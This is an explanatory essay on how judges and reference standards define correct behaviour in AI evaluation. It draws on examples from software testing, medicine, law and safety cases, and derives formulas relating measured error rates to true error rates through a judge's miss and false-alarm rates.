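# Judges and reference standards in AI evaluation: how they define correct behaviour, and what follows if they are wrong

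## What is a judge, and why does an error-rate claim depend on one?

In AI evaluation, an error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. Counting the wrong outputs requires a judge, which is any process that labels each output correct or incorrect. The judge can be a person, a panel, a program or another AI model. Most judges compare the output with a reference standard, the best available source of correct answers, such as an answer key or an expert diagnosis.

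When a developer reports that an AI system answered 1,000 questions and got 2% of them wrong, that figure depends on the judge, meaning whoever or whatever marked the answers. If a script compared the answers with a key, then 20 failed to match the key, and if a physician read them, then the physician objected to 20. To conclude that 20 answers were wrong, one must also assume that the judge rejects all the wrong answers and only those. Anyone who doubts this assumption has reason to doubt the 2%, even if the developer counted honestly and asked plenty of questions.

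### Kinds of judge

An answer key works best where a question has one short right answer. Anthropic's January 2026 engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a firm's third-quarter revenue, which a program can check by looking for an exact match. Such checks are fast and cheap, and they return the same verdict every time. They also reject good answers written in an unexpected form, so "4,200 million" may fail against a key that has "4.2 billion".

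Developers usually judge software by running a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects, passes a solution only if it makes the failing tests succeed and doesn't break the ones that already passed. The great advantage of tests over an answer key is that any program that behaves correctly can pass, however it is written. But a correct solution can fail if the tests require something the task never mentioned. Anthropic describes a flaw of this kind found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for AI agents. A task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, so an agent can do what the task asks and still fail.

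Human experts can judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether a market survey covers what it should. Medical researchers who lack a good test for a disease may ask a panel of experts to decide each patient's diagnosis, one of the methods reviewed in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019). People are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly hand the marking to an AI model. They might give the model a rubric for a customer-support conversation and have it check whether the agent showed empathy and explained the solution clearly. An AI judge can mark open-ended work at a scale no panel could manage, but it may return two different verdicts on the same conversation, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate it against human experts.

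A written behaviour standard describes what a system should and should not do. It suits conduct because nobody could list every acceptable output in advance. An airline's booking policy is a small example. In one simulated booking task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy, served the customer better than the test's designers had foreseen, and failed the test as written.

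A written standard needs a judge to apply it, but naming the judge can mislead readers about what the verdict is based on. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models help decide whether software works, and separates how a verdict is produced from where its authority comes from. "An AI model marked it" describes only how the verdict was produced. The model may have applied a written specification, criteria that a person supplied, or only what it learned in training. Just over half of the studies had no specification at all. Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one would point to in defending the verdict, and this works equally well for a human marker.

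### Two error rates and two kinds of mistake

Suppose that someone with perfect knowledge went through the developer's 1,000 answers after the judge had finished. The counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is in fact correct | 956 | 4 | 960 |
| Output is in fact wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

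The true error rate, ε, is the share of outputs that are wrong, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The measured error rate, r, is the share that the judge rejects, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The two rates differ because the judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate, m, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 4 of 960, or about 0.4%.

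The developer sees only the bottom row. A judge that caught all 10 wrong answers and also rejected 10 good ones could have produced the same 20 rejections, and the true error rate would then be 1%. A simple formula, given later, links r to ε, but it requires m and f.

To estimate those, a developer can use a calibration set, which is a set of outputs that carry both the judge's verdict and a more trusted one, say from a specialist who had more time. Agreement, meaning how often two judges, or a system and a judge, give the same verdict, doesn't show whether that verdict is true. Two judges who share a faulty answer key would agree perfectly, even where the key is wrong. Agreement can also be high simply because errors are rare. The judge in the table gives the right verdict on 972 of 1,000 outputs, or 97.2%, but lets through most of the wrong answers.

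Whether a judge's mistakes are random or systematic also matters. A tired marker who misgrades one answer in twenty at random will usually grade that answer correctly on a second look. If three such markers vote independently on each answer, the majority is wrong less than once in a hundred. A judge repeats a systematic error on a certain kind of case, so collecting more verdicts does not average it out. If the key has the wrong answer to question 417, the script will reject the right answer every time it runs.

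Dental X-rays are a real example. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. The lesions that don't show on an ordinary X-ray are mostly small ones, especially those in the spongy inner bone. However many dentists read the same image, they will tend to miss these lesions.

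Asking more questions would not correct the judge's errors either. With 1,000 questions, chance leaves the measured rate of 2% uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points in each direction, and 100,000 questions would shrink that to about 0.09. But if the judge in the table marked the larger test with the same miss and false-alarm rates, the developer would only get a more precise estimate of 2%, while the true rate stayed at 4%.

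### Software testing and medicine

Software testers call the judge a test oracle. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to tell whether an output is correct. Mughal and Bilal illustrate it with a function that should return "true" for leap years. It correctly returns "false" for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400, but the tester has to know that rule to judge the output. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, so testers use partial oracles. For example, a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong even if the tester doesn't know the correct value. Testers can also compare two programs that should agree, or compare a later version's output with a recorded output from the current one, though the record will include any existing bugs. All these oracles are fallible, as the software-testing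 site DevelopSense stresses, and passing a test against a fallible oracle cannot prove a program correct. In machine learning, the data set serves as the oracle, and Seca (2021) warns in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that the data do not always represent the problem correctly.

Medical researchers met the same difficulty when they compared new diagnostic tests with old ones. They use the best available test for a disease as the reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for a reference that identifies every patient who has the disease (100% sensitivity) and clears every patient who does not (100% specificity). For a judge used to detect wrong outputs, sensitivity is 1 − m and specificity is 1 − f. Any reference that falls short is an imperfect reference standard, and it biases the accuracy that researchers calculate for the new test.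 Researchers usually assume that the reference is perfect, and then, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, every disagreement counts against the new test. Of the 44 dental AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary identified, 34 had as their reference either a person's reading of the same image that the AI system saw or something the reviewers could not determine. Yet in human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view revealed only 27% of the disease that tissue samples confirmed. One commercial family of AI products found 92.3% of lesions when the reference was two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% when it was two specialists reading three-dimensional scans. Only the lower figure is much use to a dentist who wants to know how well the products find disease, though the two studies also differed in size, design and patients, so the change of judge may not explain the whole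 gap.

### Safety cases and defeaters

An error rate matters most when a decision depends on it. In safety engineering, such decisions often rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and its definition calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case".

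Engineers often write safety cases as claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation for an argument about AI and cyberattacks. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the system errs on at most 2% of questions". The evidence for that claim would be the marked answers, and the argument is the inference from the evidence to the claim. The paper adds a fourth element, the defeater, which is a possible fact that, if true, would refute a claim or make its evidence insufficient.

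Defeaters work in different ways. Complaint records that put the error rate at 5% would rebut the 2% claim. Mistakes in the answer key would undermine the evidence for it. If the test questions were far easier than the ones users ask, that would undercut the inference from test to use, even with flawless marking. The objection that the judge may be wrong normally undermines the evidence, as mistakes in the key do. The developer loses the reason for believing the 2% figure, but the true error rate could still be higher or lower.

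*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example from nuclear engineering, where random tests that mimic real operation can support a claim about how often a system fails when called upon. The analyst first extracts the claim "Passed N tests" from a test report. An unreliable system could also meet this claim, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The analyst therefore tightens the claim to N successive demands without failure, and no other failures.

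A reviewer may ask how anyone knows that the test oracle was correct. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a legitimate defeater, and more tightening will not remove it, since a bad oracle could pass a failing system N times in a row. The analyst has to add a branch to the case, arguing that the oracle and test procedure are sound and that the software under test is the software that will actually run. The analyst also needs evidence for a side claim that these are the only threats to the result.

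What would count as evidence that the oracle is sound? Suppose the team validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. That seems fairly strong. Bloomfield and Rushby test it by comparing two probabilities: *a*, the chance of seeing this evidence if the oracle is sound, and *b*, the chance of seeing it if the oracle is unsound. One measure they give, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

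$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

If a sound oracle would do well in the validation 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, the measure is 0.5. But if the validation used the previous version and the requirements have changed a little since then, an oracle that is wrong about the new requirements would have done just as well. The two probabilities are then equal, the measure is zero, and the validation gives no evidence that the oracle is right about the new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend putting real numbers into the formula; they think the comparison is useful even with "low" and "high". The same problem presumably arises when someone vouches for an AI judge by its record on an older model that made different kinds of mistakes.

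Doubt about a judge also compounds with doubt about the many other parts of a safety case. When every part has to hold and the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues found that a small fragment with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. If one component is the claim that the judge is sound, and the developer can only be 90% sure of it, overall confidence cannot exceed 90%, even if the other six are certain.

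Frontier AI safety cases already contain doubts of this sort. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked case. One entry, listed as open with moderate severity, concerns noisy human baselines, and the comparison that relies on them reverses on two of five tasks. An open defeater means that someone still has to supply evidence or argument at that point, not that the case will fail. That may be hard where no trusted answers exist, and *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) counts evaluation without them among the distinctive challenges of AI.

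## Does the judge decide what is correct, or only report it?

A judge can be wrong only if there is a right answer independent of its verdict, and some questions have no such answer. If a chatbot drafts two wedding toasts and asks the best man which he prefers, his choice settles the matter. But if he asks the chatbot how much paracetamol he can safely take, the safe dose does not depend on anyone's verdict. A developer could easily put both exchanges in one evaluation and report a single error rate for them.

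### Preferences, facts and ideal judges

When a best man is asked only which of two AI-written toasts he prefers, his answer determines which one is correct. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats such choices as a kind of annotation, the work of attaching judgements to data, and notes that agreement between annotators may mean little when they judge by preference. If the bride prefers the other toast, neither of them has made a mistake, so their disagreement can't be used to estimate how often either one errs.

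The record of a preference can still be wrong, because the best man might press the wrong button or skim one of the drafts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which sets out a statistical model of human labelling, allows each annotator an "individual ground truth" and separates what annotators believe from how reliably they express it. The best man's verdict on which toast he prefers also has an authority that nobody else's has. A hired rater's or AI model's choice is a guess about which toast he would like, and he can say that the guess was wrong.

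Most verdicts in AI evaluation are fallible evidence of facts that don't depend on the judge. When a model adds a column of figures, for example, the marker's opinion doesn't change the correct total. Similarly, when a model reads a dental X-ray, the number of dentists who agree doesn't affect whether the bone around the root is inflamed.

Some verdicts are estimates of what an ideal judge would decide. Suppose an AI system summarises the 600-page record of a planning inquiry, and a reviewer has an hour to decide whether the summary is fair. No instrument measures fairness, but the reviewer wouldn't say that her conclusion was right by definition. She is trying to reach the verdict she would give if she had read all 600 pages and could question the experts. Her actual verdict can be wrong because it can differ from that one. Some proposals for supervising very capable AI define the right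 answer as the output of an idealised debate that nobody could carry out in full. A developer can compare the verdicts of hurried reviewers with those of reviewers given more time on a few summaries, but nobody has the ideal judge's answers. Using an ideal judge as the standard also assumes that reviewers with unlimited time would all reach the same verdict.

The role of a label depends on what the annotators were asked. Suppose five people read an online comment and three of them call it toxic. If they were asked whether the comment breaks a platform's written policy, somebody has probably misapplied the policy, unless its wording leaves the case open. If they were asked whether the comment offended them, all five answered correctly, and reducing their answers to a single label of "toxic" discards two correct ones. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) calls the first question prescriptive, because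 it aims to enforce one interpretation, and the second descriptive, because it aims to measure how legitimate judgements vary. The paper criticises the common practice of taking a majority vote on subjective questions and presenting the result as objective truth. If a model's answer doesn't match such a label, it differs from what most of the readers said, which may be worth knowing, but it isn't wrong in the way that an incorrect sum is wrong.

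### Hart's scorer and Rawls's procedures

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a cricket scorer to separate deciding from reporting. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he was answering the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Hart begins with a game that has no official scorer, where the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. This settles disputes quickly, but the scorer may be mistaken, drunk or dishonest, and he may record a run when the batsman never moved. That run counts towards the result, but it is still a mistake, because the scoring rule hasn't changed and the scorer has a duty to apply it. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) points out that the rule gives people reasons to criticise his rulings, even though they are final.

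Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. A cricketer who says that his side has 120 runs is applying the scoring rule, just as the scorer does, though his statement is not official. A player in scorer's discretion who stated the score could only be predicting what the scorer would say. Similarly, if the marker's verdict were the only standard in an exam, an AI system's task would be to predict the marker, and working out the answer would matter only as a way of doing so.

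Hart says that players can put up with the occasional bad ruling, but if bad rulings become frequent and everyone accepts them, the game is no longer cricket but "scorer's discretion". He also thinks that rules don't settle every case. A rule has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by what he calls open texture, where whoever applies it has to choose. A ban on vehicles in a park certainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. A marker would be wrong to allow cars, but allowing the toy car would be a choice on which markers could differ.

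Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, objects that the distinction leads to a contradiction, because it would sometimes be legally correct to do what is not legally correct. This is awkward for lawyers because people must obey a final ruling even when it misapplies the law. AI evaluators can avoid the problem by using different words for what the judge rules correct and what is actually correct, as they do when they distinguish the measured error rate from the true one.

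In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks whether there is a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to meet it. His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. If equal shares are fair and the person who cuts must take the last piece, that person will cut equally. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules can guarantee it. Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. After a series of fair bets, any distribution of the money is fair, because there is no independent standard for who should have won.

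Some judges in AI evaluation come close to Rawls's example of cutting a cake, where the procedure reliably produces the right result. If a model claims to have found two factors of a large number, a program can multiply them to check. Most judges are more like his example of a criminal trial, where a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. If a developer shows that the markers were well qualified and kept to the rubric, that gives some reason to trust them, but it doesn't show that their verdicts were right.

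The wedding toast resembles Rawls's fair bet, so the same two conditions apply. First, people must enter the bets freely and nobody may cheat. A user doesn't choose between two replies under fair conditions if the system has misled him about what they contain. Second, the procedure must actually take place. Just as a distribution of money isn't fair merely because fair bets could have produced it, a user doesn't prefer an output merely because an AI model predicts that he would choose it.

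### Can a definition make the judge infallible?

A developer may try to settle arguments about the judge by defining an error as any answer that the marking script rejects. If the script rejected 20 of 1,000 answers, the error rate on those answers is then exactly 2%. The script's miss rate and false-alarm rate are both zero by definition, and an expert who spent more time on the answers could not overturn the 2% figure.

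That is consistent, and it is enough for some purposes. A competition can award the win to the highest score on a fixed key, and a buyer can agree to pay for software that passes a certain test suite. It becomes a problem when someone uses the 2% to argue that the system is safe. The argument is usually that the system makes few errors and harm comes from errors, so the system does little harm. In the claim that harm comes from errors, "error" has to mean an answer that is actually wrong, because a dangerous dose makes a patient ill whether or not the script accepted the answer.

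In the earlier invented example, 40 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the script accepted 24 of those. Suppose the questions are about drug doses and one wrong answer in ten injures somebody. A developer who counts the 20 rejected answers as the errors would predict two injuries, but the 40 wrong answers would lead to about four. Now suppose the developer withholds every answer the script rejects. The answers that reach patients would contain no errors by the developer's definition, yet they would still include the 24 wrong ones, enough for two or three injuries.

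The developer could repair the argument by adding the premise that answers the script accepts seldom hurt anyone. But to support that premise, the developer would have to show that the script misses few dangerous answers, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

People can genuinely prefer a reply that is worse for them. Someone with chest pain may prefer a reply that tells him to rest over one that tells him to call an ambulance. He can't be wrong about which he prefers, but he may die if he follows that reply's advice. The statement "Users preferred this model's replies in 70% of comparisons" can therefore be exactly true and still be little evidence of what happens to the users.

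*Position* (2026) gives a reply similar to the definitional one, but more philosophical. It says that every ground truth, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct, is a human construction and not an objective truth. That seems right about the answers in a data set. People choose the categories, recruit the annotators and decide how to combine their labels. The documentation of ImageNet-1k, a well-known set of labelled pictures, doesn't explain these choices well enough for others to judge whether the data set suits their needs. But something people construct can still be wrong, as a map is if it shows a bridge that doesn't exist. *Position* accepts that inattention and lack of expertise cause some of the differences between annotators, though it holds that others can't be dismissed as mistakes.

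### Federal judges and GPT-5 on the same case

In a recent legal experiment, a score could be perfect or little better than a coin flip, depending on the standard used. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. GPT-5 and the federal judges are both being marked here, and the judge in the evaluator's sense is an answer key that Klerman and Spamann derived from the law.

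In the case, a woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska would let her recover all of it, while Kansas, as the law stood in the materials, capped such damages at $250,000. The only question is which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann varied three things. First, the court sat either in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived. Second, the accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Third, either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character, which should make no legal difference. GPT-5 decided each of the eight resulting versions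 25 times, from the same briefs and legal texts that the federal judges had read.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The federal judges did so in 32 of 61 rulings, or 52%. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they may do better in real courtrooms.

Posner and Saran could instead have used the federal judges' rulings as the answer key, much as many evaluators mark a model against expert answers. The counts in the paper's appendix are detailed enough to work out what the result would have been. The right-hand column of the table adds an imaginary program that ignores the case and always answers "Nebraska".

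| Key | GPT-5 matches | "Always Nebraska" matches |
|---|---|---|
| The law, as the experimenters read it | 8 of 8 versions | 4 of 8 versions |
| The majority of federal judges | 5 of 8 versions | 7 of 8 versions |
| Each federal judge's own ruling | 32 of 61 rulings | 42 of 61 rulings |

If GPT-5 had been marked against the individual rulings, its measured error rate would have been 48%, higher than that of a program that answered without reading the cases. Some of the majorities rest on very few rulings (only two federal judges decided one of the versions), but the pattern is strong. The federal judges chose Nebraska in 69% of their rulings, though it was correct in only 54%. Posner and Saran suspect that the judges disliked a cap that would leave a seriously injured woman with a third of her damages, but the sample is too small to establish this.

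In an earlier version of the experiment, GPT-4o, an older model, followed the law about 90% of the time. All 21 of its wrong rulings were for Nebraska in South Dakota cases where the friends had lived in Kansas. Of the 23 federal judges who decided such cases, 17 also chose Nebraska, so an answer key made from the majority's rulings would have marked GPT-4o's 21 mistakes as correct. In 12 of GPT-4o's 21 wrong rulings and 9 of the judges' 17, the mistake was to use where the friends lived by the time of the lawsuit, when the law requires using where they lived at the time of the accident.

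The legal key may be faulty as well. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always selects the state where both parties lived. The legal commentary that South Dakota's courts have adopted describes this state only as "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and some of the materials allow a court to depart from it for various reasons. In Hart's terms, these cases may lie in the open texture of the standard. South Dakota accounted for 26 of the federal judges' 29 departures from the key. If its standard permits either answer, the outcomes of those 26 rulings aren't errors, although 14 of the rulings rested on the mistake about where the friends lived. Wyoming's rule is much clearer, and 3 of 13 federal judges departed from it, while GPT-5 followed it in all 100 of its runs. GPT-5 therefore still did better than the judges, but by a smaller margin.

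Posner and Saran also consider the legal realist view that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, and that the law may be better for it. On that view, the federal judges' rulings might be evidence of what good judging requires, and GPT-5's perfect score would show only that it follows rules. Collecting more rulings won't settle whether the realists are right, so someone testing whether an AI system would make a good judge has to define a good ruling before marking any.

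### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives makers of medical tests nonbinding guidance on how to report comparisons between a new test and an older one that is sometimes wrong. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. If the comparator isn't a reference standard, the manufacturer does the same arithmetic but reports "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparator's positives that the new test also calls positive, and negative percent agreement is the share of the comparator's negatives that the new test also calls negative.

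A worked example with 220 patients shows why the wording matters. The new test agrees with the older one on 40 of its 44 positives (90.9%) and 171 of its 176 negatives (97.2%). Against a reference standard, it detects 44 of 51 patients who have the disease (86.3%) and is negative for 168 of 169 who do not (99.4%). Both tests give the same wrong result for seven patients. If the manufacturer had called the agreement figures sensitivity and specificity, it would have overstated the new test's sensitivity and understated its specificity.

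FDA also discourages reporting a single overall agreement figure. In another of its examples, two new tests each agree with the comparator on 96.5% of 572 people, but one picks up 67.8% of the comparator's positives and the other 97.6%. Agreement also changes with the mix of patients. With four times as many healthy people in the first example, positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test is any worse. Likewise, an AI model's agreement with a marker on hard benchmark questions may be a poor guide to their agreement on everyday ones.

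The FDA changed its view of what counts as a reference standard for diagnostic tests. Its 2003 draft guidance referred to a "perfect standard", one that clinicians regard as having a negligible risk of false results. The final version asks only for the best available method, as determined by opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. A manufacturer may therefore report sensitivity against a standard that sometimes errs, so what counts as "accuracy" is partly a matter of convention. This lends a little support to the view that the judge decides what is correct. Because the standard can err, the FDA wants manufacturers to describe which one they chose, why they chose it and its likely weaknesses. If a panel of experts has to construct the standard, it should do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

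AI developers could borrow the wording at almost no cost. Posner and Saran's abstract says of GPT-5 that "the LLM makes no errors at all". In the FDA's style, that claim might read:

The experimenters gave GPT-5 eight versions of one hypothetical case, 25 times each. GPT-5 agreed with their key in all 100 runs where the key was Kansas and all 100 where it was Nebraska (the 95% interval for each is 96.3% to 100%, reflecting only variation between runs). For South Dakota, the key assumes that the court must apply the law of the state where both parties lived.

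With that wording, a lawyer who thinks South Dakota's courts have a choice can see which 100 runs to set aside.

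## How do a judge's mistakes change the measured error rate?

A reader who knows how a developer chose the judge still can't say how far the measured error rate lies from the true one. For that, the reader needs the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. An output can end up among the rejections in two ways. Either it is wrong and the judge notices, or it is correct and the judge raises a false alarm. A share ε of the outputs are wrong, and the judge catches a fraction 1 − m of them. The other 1 − ε are correct, and the judge rejects a fraction f of those. Adding the two groups gives the measured error rate:

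$$r = \varepsilon(1-m) + (1-\varepsilon)f$$

The hypothetical judge that missed 60% of wrong answers and rejected about 0.4% of correct ones would produce the measured error rate of 2% if the true rate were 4%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for AI judges in terms of accuracy, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also gives it. The equation only counts the judge's right and wrong verdicts, so it holds for any judge, as long as m and f are the judge's error rates on the outputs being evaluated. Most of the difficulty comes from using values of m and f measured on other outputs.

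### Why the measured rate can be too high or too low

Lee and colleagues illustrate the equation with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Real judges can be worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that developers use in training, reports that one AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

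Suppose the judge with m = 30% and f = 10% marks 1,000 outputs from a system that errs 2% of the time. It catches 14 of the 20 wrong outputs and rejects 98 of the 980 correct ones. The measured error rate is 11.2%, more than five times the true rate, and seven of every eight rejected outputs are correct. The table shows the same judge's results as the system's true error rate rises.

| True error rate | Wrong outputs accepted, per 1,000 | Correct outputs rejected, per 1,000 | Measured error rate |
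|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 2% | 6 | 98 | 11.2% |
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 16% |
| 25% | 75 | 75 | 25% |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 40% |

False alarms push the measured rate up and misses pull it down, so the difference between the two rates is

$$r - \varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)f - \varepsilon m$$

A system that rarely errs gives the judge hundreds of correct outputs to reject by mistake and only a handful of wrong ones to miss. False alarms therefore outnumber misses, and the system looks worse than it is. As the true rate rises, the judge has more wrong outputs to miss and fewer correct ones to reject, and eventually the system looks better than it is. The bias changes sign where the two kinds of mistake are equally numerous, that is, where (1 − ε)f = εm. Solving for ε gives

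$$\varepsilon = \frac{f}{f+m}$$

For this judge, the measured error rate equals the true rate when the true rate is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. At that point it misjudges 150 outputs in every 1,000, but the mistakes cancel because it passes 75 incorrect outputs and fails 75 correct ones. For the MATH-500 judge, the two rates are equal at about 33%.

A faulty judge can make a system look better than it is even when the system errs rarely, so a developer cannot assume that the measured rate is a safe overestimate. The judge in the table does overstate low error rates, but the judge that measured 2% when the true rate was 4% understated the rate, because its crossover is at about 0.7%.

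Developers most want to claim low error rates, and the main worry about such claims is that the judge misses errors. The measured rate r includes the correct outputs that the judge rejects, so a low r already shows that false alarms are few. A judge with f = 10% would hardly ever produce a measured rate of 2%, because it would reject about a tenth of the outputs even from a flawless system. A low r does not limit the miss rate m, since a judge that accepts everything also produces a low r.

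When errors are very rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate can make a judge greatly overestimate how common they are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) examines this problem for platforms that use an AI model to estimate how much of their content breaks the rules. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the model misses 10% of those posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10.9 posts per 1,000, nearly eleven times the true number. Halving the miss rate would barely change this figure, but halving the false-alarm rate would reduce it to 5.9. As a proportion of the true error rate ε, a false-alarm rate of f adds roughly f/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, while a miss rate of m subtracts only m.

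The paper also warns against measuring m and f on a convenient sample when some items count more than others in the quantity being estimated. To estimate the share of views that go to bad posts, a platform needs the model's error rates weighted by views. These will differ from the simple averages if the model does worse on widely seen posts.

### Comparing two systems

If a judge has the same m and f for both systems in a comparison, the better system gets the better score as long as m + f is less than 1, but the judge's mistakes shrink the measured difference. Each percentage point of true improvement lowers the measured error rate by 1 − m − f points, or 0.6 points for the judge with m = 30% and f = 10%. If m + f equals 1, the judge rejects correct and wrong outputs equally often, and the measured rate is the same for every system.

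A judge can rank two systems in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system lowers the true error rate from 37% to 35%. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones for both versions, the measured error rate should fall by 1.7 points. But if it rejects 13% of the new version's correct outputs, perhaps because their format is unfamiliar, the measured error rate rises from 41.45% to 41.7%.

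### How far apart can the two rates be?

Often nobody knows m and f separately, but someone can say roughly how often the judge is wrong overall. An auditor might have found that 1% of the entries in an answer key are mistaken. Let η be an upper limit on the share of outputs that the judge gets wrong, counting both misses and false alarms. Misses make up εm of all outputs and false alarms (1 − ε)f. The gap between the two error rates is the difference between these amounts, and the difference between two amounts that can't be negative is never more than their sum:

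$$|r-\varepsilon| = |(1-\varepsilon)f-\varepsilon m| \le (1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon m \le \eta$$

So the true error rate ε is at most r + η. Even a perfect score against this judge (r = 0) shows only that ε ≤ η.

Suppose an answer key covers 1,000 questions, each with one right answer, and 10 of its entries are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will have a measured error rate of 1%, because its answers differ from those 10 entries. It will therefore rank below a system that matches the whole key, which has a measured error rate of 0% despite giving 10 wrong answers.

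The limit is useful because it can be calculated from one number, but it is restrictive when error rates are low. A developer who wants to show that a system errs on fewer than one output in 1,000 needs a judge that is wrong less often than that, or some knowledge of whether the judge's mistakes raise or lower the measured error rate.

Assuming a small η can also be circular. If the judge accepts every output, its mistakes are the system's errors, so claiming that the judge is wrong on at most 0.1% of these outputs is the same as claiming that the system is wrong on at most 0.1% of them. Evidence for a small η has to come from outside the test, for example from an audit in which specialists work out the answers without seeing the key or the system's output.

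### When the judge rejects nothing

Safety tests often find no failures. A measured rate of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero, because a system that fails once in 10,000 tries will usually get through 1,000 without failing. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, made this point to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. It recommends a formula often called the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

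The derivation is short. If the judge rejects each output with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it rejects none of n outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

The exact solution is r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for small medical trials. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 outputs and no rejections, the bound is 0.1%. If r were any higher, the chance of seeing no rejections would be less than 5%.

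Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to get harmful replies out of AI models. If testers score no replies as harmful across 520 prompts, the size of a benchmark called AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%. Kaur adds that this bound applies to the harm rate under the testers' scoring rule. A stricter rule that also counts borderline replies would produce a higher rate from the same model.

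The rule of three therefore bounds r, while a safety argument needs a bound on ε. Since the judge rejects at least the wrong outputs that it catches, r is never less than ε(1 − m). If r is at most 3/n, then

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

False alarms don't affect this bound because they could only have made a run with no rejections less likely. The table gives the bound for 3,000 outputs with no rejections.

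| Miss rate | Bound on the true error rate | Outputs a perfect judge would need for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 30% | 0.14% | 2,100 |
| 60% | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 90% | 1% | 300 |
| 99% | 10% | 30 |
| 100% | None | No number |

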